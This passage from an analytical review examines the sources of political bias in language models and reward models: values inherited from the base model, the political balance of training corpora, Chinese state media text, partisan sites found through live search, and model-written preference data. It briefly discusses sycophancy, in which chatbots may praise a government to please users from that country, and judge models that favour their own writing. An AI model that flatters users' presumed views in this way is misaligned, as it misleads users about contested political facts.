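The mildly liberal model scores the most liberal answer 0.49 higher than the most conservative one, so it would lean left on Fulay and colleagues' test. Yet it matches the divided group far better than it matches the liberals. Different reward models would also rank the groups in much the same order, because how divided a group is does not depend on the model. That could explain some of the consistency Elle found.

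This reconciliation is plausible but unproven. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested language models, and reward models may behave differently. A better comparison would use liberal and conservative groups with equal levels of internal disagreement, so that any remaining difference in how closely a model matches them would reflect the direction of their opinions.

The paired statements also have a weakness, because both options are partisan. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that some of the left lean in earlier audits may come from forcing chatbots to agree or disagree when they would otherwise present both sides. A reward model might likewise score a balanced answer above both statements in a TwinViews pair. Training would then push a chatbot towards balance, even though the reward model preferred the left-leaning statement to the right-leaning one.

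Scoring isolated statements also differs from a reward model's usual task of judging answers to users' requests. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), adding a suitable instruction to bare test items sometimes reversed the result. One reward model went from scoring stereotypes lower than their opposites to scoring them higher. Elle tried many formats and found that the order of the scores hardly changed, but this was a limited check because it used only one survey question.

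Elle also told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a political party. This made little difference, and most models matched a group's real answers better without the instruction. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, by contrast, chatbots changed their answers sharply when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The reward models Elle tested were older and mostly small, so they may not resemble the ones used to train those chatbots.

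### Values inherited from the base model

Neither study could establish where a reward model's preferences came from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian, Jessica Thompson and colleagues investigated one possible source. They tested ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by reward. They then compared words for two kinds of value that psychologists distinguish. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

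Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with about four communion words and two agency words for a Llama reward model. The difference appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. One scored variations of "Love" highest, and the other scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

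Christian and colleagues traced the difference back through earlier stages of training using log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Both as base models and after instruction training, Llama already assigned relatively higher probabilities to agency words, and Gemma to communion words.

Log-probabilities can also act as a reward. Training with a reward multiplies an answer's odds by an amount that depends on its score, so researchers can work backwards from any two models to the reward that would turn the first into the second:

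implicit reward = β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the first) + a constant

Suppose the first model gives "Freedom" a 5% chance and the second gives it 40%. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. Training would therefore have to give "Freedom" a high reward to turn the first model into the second. DPO relies on the same relationship.

The raw formula can give high scores to strings that neither model would ever write. For example, a meaningless string with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the first model and a one-in-a-billion chance under the second would have a log ratio of 6.9, higher than that of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models, which gives "Freedom" a score of about 0.47 and the string a score of practically zero.

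They used this measure to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

To test whether raters' judgements could remove this inherited difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. They then trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank with more data, and roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to largely remove it.

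That is about ten times as many pairs as the public dataset MultiPref contains. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap. Another developer's reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that developer used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

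These results limit what researchers can infer about raters from a reward model. Shapira and colleagues call a systematic tilt in the reward a "statistical footprint" of the feedback, but their analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it perfectly. With realistic amounts of data, some of the tilt may come from the base model.

Biased ratings can still affect a chatbot's answers. When Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotypical job recommendations, and even more stereotypical film recommendations.

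### From love and freedom to party politics

Agency and communion do not correspond neatly to right and left. "Freedom", for example, appears in conservative arguments against gun control and in liberal arguments for abortion rights. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values that psychologists have linked to politics. Liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. On the positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Each family favoured a mixture of liberal and conservative values, so these results do not show that either is more left-wing.

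A reward model's scores for single words also may not predict its scores for political arguments. A model that ranks "authority" highly as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is may still give a low score to an argument for longer prison sentences. The experiment shows that a reward model can inherit values and how persistent those values can be, but it does not show that the model inherits a party preference.

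Inheritance from Pythia, the base model for all of Fulay and colleagues' fact-trained reward models, could still explain their puzzling result. Some of the reward models were trained on very little new data. The 4,000 facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini make only about 2,000 pairs, far fewer than the smallest dataset in Christian and colleagues' experiment. If Pythia already associated left-leaning statements with text that sounds reliable, a little training on facts could bring out that association without teaching the model anything about labour unions.

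There is some evidence against this. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which base models looked relatively right-leaning and moved left only during later training. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that this shift was partly an artefact of how the models responded to the labels and order of the answers. A more direct check would compare the probabilities that Pythia, before any training on facts, assigns to the two statements in each TwinViews pair, adjusting for their length and wording.

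## Political text in training corpora

A base model has learned only from text, so if it leans one way politically, its training corpus is the most likely source. A whole corpus is too large for anyone to read, since the text for Olmo 3's first training stage alone takes up about four terabytes. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled six training datasets to estimate how much political text they contain and which way it leans. They then compared the samples with the answers of models trained on those datasets. The figures below come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

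### Counting political documents

Four of the datasets are corpora for base models. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 were used in the first two stages of training Olmo 3, RefinedWeb was used to train Falcon2, another open model, and the Pile was used to train Pythia, the model family on which Fulay and colleagues built their reward models. The other two datasets contain the example answers and the preference data for Olmo 3's later training. The researchers chose model families whose corpora do not overlap, so that shared training data could not explain any political lean the models have in common.

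They drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others, except the preference data, which they processed whole. They skipped code and mathematics and discarded text in other languages, so the percentages describe only the English prose in the training data. Two language models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document left- or right-leaning, they kept that label. If the models chose opposite sides, they used the label from Google's model.

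| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, first stage) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, second stage) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data (Olmo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

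Political documents make up about 5.4% of the four corpora on average and 2.5% of the two later datasets. The later datasets are more lopsided toward the left because the right-leaning share falls more steeply. Between Dolma 3 and the example answers, it falls by more than 80%, while the left-leaning share falls by about 40%.

Some of that text may be political only in a loose sense. Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic, and some of the common topics in the example answers had typical words such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect". Those words suggest a chatbot responding to a request for something demeaning. The classifier's instructions list "social justice" among left-leaning positions, so a polite refusal to mock a minority could count as left-leaning. Conservatives might well agree with that label, but such a refusal is a different kind of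 text from an argument for higher taxes.

The ratio for the preference data is even harder to interpret, because DPO trains a model on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, both of which were written by models here. If both answers in every pair leaned left equally, the dataset would look very left-leaning, but the model would learn nothing political from it. A single ratio for the whole dataset does not show whether the preferred answers leaned further left than the rejected ones.

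### Errors in the labels

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 American news articles whose slant human readers had already judged. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it usually mistook the rest for neutral. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83% of the time and its right-leaning labels 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that they probably undercounted left-leaning text. If the same error rates applied to Dolma 3, its true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text would be about 2.3 instead of 1.77.

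However, the error rates may not carry over from news articles to the web. About 39% of the test articles were neutral, compared with 94% of Dolma 3. If the classifier mislabeled just 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as political, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of the political documents it found. If they consistently favored one side, they would distort the ratio. The other test used 145 documents from a training corpus, but all of them were political, so it could not detect this kind of error.

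The instructions also give the classifier examples of partisan vocabulary. They list "estate tax" as left-wing, so the term could shift the classifier's rating of a dry legal guide to inheritance to the left.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80–86% of these documents came from outlets whose slanted articles mostly leaned left. The count included only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, although they describe the estimate as independent of the classifier. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were on the left, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would have looked almost as lopsided.

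The evidence for the direction of the imbalance is fairly convincing, because the imbalance appears in all six datasets and the measured errors mostly undercount left-leaning text, but its size is uncertain. An imbalance also doesn't imply that developers should correct it. The researchers want developers to document what their corpora contain, and don't argue for equal amounts of text from each side.

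### Comparing documents with answers

A lopsided corpus matters here only if the model picks up its lean. To test this, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues and had GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, decide whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. They scored a dataset's stance on an issue as follows, where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones:

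stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a stance of 0.59. On economic policy, 397 documents supported the free market and 1,153 opposed it, a stance of −0.49.

The researchers scored the models on the same issues with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in six wordings, under 12 sets of instructions and with 30 repeats. They then calculated the correlation between each model's eight stances and those of its training data:

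| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after imitation | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
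| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven figures come from one model family. The Olmo 3 base model took the same side as the later versions on all eight issues, though its position on two of them was too weak to distinguish from zero. Raters could have influenced that model only through text that happened to be on the web.

The evidence is weaker for Pythia, which often failed to give a usable answer, had no clear position on four of the issues, and slightly favoured restricting migration, whereas documents in the Pile slightly opposed it. So the left-leaning text in the Pile does not establish that Pythia had a left lean that Fulay and colleagues' reward models could have inherited.

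Ceron and colleagues say that a correlation does not prove cause, and this one calls for more caution than its size suggests because it rests on only eight policies. Four are left-wing, such as a larger welfare state, and four are right-wing, such as tighter budgets. A dataset and a model that both lean left will therefore tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the other four, which is enough for a high correlation. For example, a model with a stance of +0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would have a correlation of 0.91 with the real figures for RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon2's, without having learned anything specific about any issue.

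The corpora also resemble each other. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, so a model should match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. This makes the choice of model families with separate corpora less useful. That choice rules out a shared dataset as the explanation, but the result could still come from anything else the models have in common. Comparing Falcon2 with the Pile, and Pythia with RefinedWeb, would indicate how much of each correlation is specific to the model's own corpus. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the datasets and most of the models, which suggests a closer link between them, but it is one issue out of eight.

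The correlation also ignores how strong a stance is, so it would not have changed if imitation had doubled the strength of each of the model's stances. Ceron and colleagues infer that the lean is largely in place by the end of pretraining, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 after imitation. But the example answers had significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues, so later training could have made the model considerably more partisan.

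### Whether base models lean

An older study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents. Four were base models and five had been trained further, and only the further-trained models resembled liberals. Taken alone, this result would make the corpus a poor explanation for the left lean of chatbots.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Part of the older shift may be an artefact of how the answers were labelled and ordered, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect. The studies also used different measures. The 2023 study measured similarity to groups of Americans, whereas a positive stance in Ceron and colleagues' test means only that a model agreed more often than it disagreed. Many policies in European voting guides are popular with centrist voters, so agreeing with them does not place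 a model to the left of the public.

Bladon and Bent provide stronger evidence against the corpus as the source of political lean. Qwen 2.5's base model learned mainly from Chinese text, but the model favoured China only after Alibaba trained it further. Under the simplest version of the corpus explanation, a model takes the side of whoever wrote most of its text, so the base model should already have favoured China.

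Still, later training may have brought out associations that the base model had already learned. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to change the pretraining text and keep the later training the same.

### Chinese state media in a web corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports six studies. They concentrate on China because its government's influence on the media can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as ordinary articles. The researchers had 530,694 such articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

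Their first study looked for this material in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text in many languages. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored from 0 to 1 how much these overlapped with the state articles. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match, because menus and advertisements on web pages dilute any copied text. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

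The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the text had evidently spread by copying, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of it.

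Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized text from state media. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A model is very unlikely to produce the right ten words in a row unless they were in its training data, so this is good evidence that the models were trained on the text. The test didn't measure whether the text affected the opinions expressed in the models' output.

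### Adding state media to a model

In the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training text. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date. They trained a third on random Chinese documents from CulturaX, with both kinds of state media removed. Every copy then received the same further training in English.

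The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about the country's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the original model, which had not been trained on the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, each model should give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China's system as a form of democracy.

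The comparison copies help explain this result. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, including the random web pages, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled articles about similar events. Topic alone therefore can't explain the shift, and the wording of the scripts or the positions they take must also have mattered. The difference also survived the later training, whereas Ceron and colleagues' correlations could not settle whether such differences do.

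The 80% figure measures how consistently the answers shifted, not how far. A model whose answers became slightly more favorable on most questions would score the same as one whose answers became far more favorable. The experiment also trained the model on a concentrated set of one kind of text after the rest of its pretraining, whereas a company's corpus mixes such text with trillions of words from other sources. Llama 2's limited exposure to Chinese probably made its answers easier to shift. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 addresses the model's age but not how the text was introduced.

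The effect was weaker in other languages. Among these, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in Korean and English. The researchers could then look for this pattern in commercial chatbots, whose training they could not alter.

### Asking in two languages

If state media had influenced those chatbots, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, unlabelled and translated into one language. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked the answer to the Chinese question about half the time.

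With a language model as judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for a smaller Claude model and 88.2% for a larger one. Questions in Chinese also drew more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea from several models, but not about Britain or the United States. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the pattern was the same.

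Another explanation is sycophancy. A prompt written in Chinese strongly suggests that the user is Chinese, so a chatbot might praise the Chinese government to match the user's presumed views, whether or not it learned that praise from Publicity Department text.

The sixth study gives some reason to doubt this. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, and asked chatbots about each country's politics in that language and in English. In countries with little press freedom, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. If chatbots were simply flattering users, the local-language answers should have been more favourable in every country. A subtler kind of flattery could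 still explain the results if chatbots expect Danes to criticise their government and Turkmens to praise theirs.

A comparison of countries may also be confounded, because press freedom correlates with much else, such as wealth and the amount of text online. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations and rest their case on the six studies together. That seems fair, because the alternative explanations differ from study to study. For instance, sycophancy might explain the language gap in commercial chatbots, but not why scripted news moved Llama further than other news did.

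Bladon and Bent's results for base models fit Waight and colleagues' account rather well. All seven base models became at least slightly more favourable to China when the question was in Chinese, before raters or instructions had influenced them. The shifts were mostly small, and the translations imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may have led the models to produce the kind of text that usually follows such prose. Bladon and Bent found no reliable evidence that asking in Chinese moved chat models towards China more than it moved the matching base models.

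The chatbots tested in the Nature paper are now old, so the team reran three of the studies on current models for a companion website, also called *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Every current model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and local-language answers still tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases than the older ones. Larger models memorise more text of every kind, so this increase alone does not show that state influence is growing.

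### Partisan news and Reddit

Party politics in a democracy differs from scripted news in a one-party state. The nearest equivalent experiment on party politics is older and used much weaker models. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* continued training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. The researchers made six corpora of similar size, three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and three from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. They removed text that a classifier labelled hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

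Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass Test, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from 10 (authoritarian) to −10 (libertarian). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

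The researchers also divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first became president. In most cases, models trained on the later text were further from the political centre than models trained on the earlier text. Here a more polarized public produced more partisan models, although the topics of the news also changed. Humans wrote the text in both periods, so this is only one step of the suspected loop.

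Even modest shifts affected other tasks, producing partisan bias that a questionnaire would miss. After further training to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions of RoBERTa flagged false claims from right-leaning outlets more readily than those from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. For example, both right-leaning versions failed to flag an inaccurate claim by Trump about crime, and both left-leaning versions failed to flag one by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, about the price of water.

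These small shifts may not conflict with the 80% figure for Chinese scripts, because one study measured distance on a scale and the other counted which of two answers was warmer. But there is also reason to expect American partisan text to have less effect. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most if it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases nearly word for word, and writes in a language that few outsiders use and that is scarce in training data. American parties meet the first condition and, to some extent, the second. They don't meet the third, since English is the most abundant language in most corpora and each party's text competes with the other's.

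The content of a corpus also depends on which text is available for training. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for their articles or, like the New York Times, have sued to keep them out of training data. If partisan publishers are also usually free, because their backers fund them to reach readers, then copyright and paywalls could change the political balance of a corpus without any change in what people write.

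### Pages from live search

A chatbot can also take in political text without being trained on it. When a user asks about current events, many chatbots send a query to a search engine, copy parts of the pages it returns into the prompt, and write an answer from them. The text affects that answer but doesn't change the model. Text used in training can affect answers that cite no source, and its effect lasts until the developer trains the model again.

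NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots' live search before the 2026 American midterm elections. It asked seven chatbots election questions related to 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side, and published the results in Politico that September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site. Only one answer labeled a cited site as partisan.

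ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, as the percentages imply, that is 17 answers and 7, so smaller differences between chatbots mean little. The overall rate also doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose questions on which these sites had relevant content. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots.

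Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributes this difference to the progressive networks publishing much more often during the test. If so, the imbalance reflects the supply of articles rather than the chatbots' preferences. However, the audit only counted citations and did not measure whether the answers favoured the sites' candidates.

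Other tests suggest that a single publisher can gain influence quickly, and that the choice of search system matters. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built using AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT picked up a group of sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

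In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines, whose results they draw on. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or accepted a false premise, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. For the most part, the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines listed them.

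Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot's answer draws on training or search. The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites in Novaknown's account, registered its web address on 30 May 2026. A chatbot that cited it that summer had almost certainly found it through search, because developers usually finish collecting a corpus months before they release a model. For older sites, a researcher can ask the chatbot the same question with search switched off. An auditor who leaves search on may attribute a political lean to the model's training when it came from that day's search results, and a later audit may find that the lean has gone even though the model has not changed.

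## Model-written answers and labels in preference data

Models usually write the answers that raters compare, although developers often describe preference data as human preferences. Models also do much of the judging, and some paid raters may ask a chatbot to do their work. This could weaken the influence of raters' politics on a chatbot, and could also pass an earlier model's political lean on to a later one.

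### Choosing among similar answers

Raters can choose only from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious answer, researchers cannot tell from the ratings how many people would have preferred it.

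Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compared the range of people's preferences with the range of models' answers. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

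Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include personal autonomy, diversity and gender equality. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score for it.

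In every country, people's positions varied widely around the middle. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the models' lowest scores. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

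The direction of this difference is more certain than its size. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, a person's position on each came from about seven choices, so someone choosing at random could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. Each model answered every request, so chance affected the models' scores less. The main analysis also excluded every case where someone chose Llama's default answer, so it ignored times when people liked what a model normally writes.

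These dimensions also differ from party politics. Zhang and colleagues say they correlate with common political divides, and define self-expression values to include support for environmental protection and LGBTQ+ equality. But we can infer little about a model's views on taxes from its position on these dimensions.

The lack of variety matters for preference data because developers usually have models write the candidate answers independently. When the 21 models wrote sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival one. A rater with traditional values could therefore choose an answer that reflected them in about one set in seven. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably increase the variety of values, since different words can express the same values.

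### Asking for different values

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four answers at once, instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of answer in a set makes another of that kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

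To test whether the extra variety changes what a model learns, they used about 5,500 opening prompts from the PRISM dataset. A GPT-4o judge replaced the human raters and always picked the answer closest to a given value, such as the most traditional one. They trained models on these choices, and the same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A result of 50% means that training made no difference. The table gives the results for DPO, following a round of imitation, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

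| Value the judge favoured | One model, answers written separately | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

When one model wrote each answer separately, even a judge that always chose the most traditional answer did not make the trained model more traditional. Drawing the answers from 21 models helped only a little. Using the same judge for training and testing may have inflated the percentages, but any inflation would have affected all three conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the large differences between them.

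Raters' politics may have little effect on a chatbot if the answers they compare are politically alike. That would limit amplification through the suspected loop, but it would also preserve any political lean the answering model already has, because a more conservative group of raters would have few conservative answers to choose from.

It could also help explain the results of two of the earlier experiments. Ali and colleagues deliberately varied the answers, and their liberal-trained and conservative-trained models differed. The small experiment on different countries' ratings used ordinary PRISM answers and found no clear differences.

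With negatively correlated sampling, a model still determines which values count as diverse. It might write a caricature of a conservative answer, or omit a position that rarely appears in its training corpus. Raters would then choose from a wider range of answers that still might not include what they would have said themselves.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, the dataset in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little preference for agreeable answers. Its 3,603 raters, from the same five countries, made 233,319 comparisons in 2025, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The instructions told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from the method and the fourth was Llama's default answer.

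At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt. With several raters per prompt, researchers can check whether disagreement is related to the groups people belong to or is random.

The dataset is less useful for studying disagreement between parties. Llama wrote the prompts that many raters had in common, and the researchers instructed it to avoid politics, misinformation and human rights. Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, but other raters did not judge the answers to those prompts.

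The researchers recorded raters' political orientation without trying to balance it. In Italy, 27% of the raters placed themselves on the left and 9% on the right, while in India about 18% placed themselves on each side.

### How Olmo 3's preference pairs were made

In Community Alignment, people at least made the choices. The preference data for the chat version of Olmo 3 cover about 260,000 prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues describe three ways of producing the pairs, none of which uses human raters:

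- **Large model against small model.** Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth its size, wrote the rejected one.
- **A model as judge.** Several models answered each prompt, and a GPT model from OpenAI judged the answers. The first version did not improve Olmo 3, probably because all the answers were good. The developers then made sure that weaker models took part and used the worst answer as the rejected one.
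- **Longer conversations.** Models extended 10,000 single prompts into conversations of several turns. A stronger and a weaker model then wrote the preferred and rejected versions of the last answer.

The method depends on the contrast between the two answers in each pair. When the developers trained a reasoning version of Olmo 3 to imitate the larger Qwen model's answers, its performance fell. Training it to prefer those same answers to the smaller model's raised its performance.

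Ceron and colleagues measured a left lean in the dataset and describe this stage as the one in which the model learns "human preferences". But no human raters compared Olmo 3's answers, so such comparisons cannot have caused the lean. If the pairs taught Olmo 3 a political lean, possible sources include a political difference between the large and small Qwen models and the GPT judge's preferences.

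People still influenced the data indirectly. About 30,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Alibaba and OpenAI may also have used human ratings to train the models that wrote and judged the answers. Any political effect of those ratings would have reached Olmo 3 through another company's model and would be very hard to trace to particular raters.

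The developers also chose the final version from this stage partly by "vibe tests", their term for trying out the candidates and judging the answers informally. They knew that judge models tend to favour long answers, so they limited the difference in length between the two answers in chat pairs to 100 tokens. They mention no similar correction for political differences in their account of the pairs. However, they did remove some example answers for the reasoning version whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values".

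Like Olmo 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on model-written answers judged by a model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes one round of DPO in which GPT-4o judged answers written by GPT-4o itself, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4. Judge models can rate their own writing more highly, so any political tendency in GPT-4o could have influenced both the answers and the choice between them.

### Models labelling abortion tweets

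A model that supplies labels may misread political text. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each on 280 tweets about abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, 16.4% supported it and 16.1% did neither. Kotte asked the models to label the tweets under four sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage that each model labelled as opposed:

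| Instructions | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Emphasis on safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Act as a text-classification function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reason briefly before answering | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

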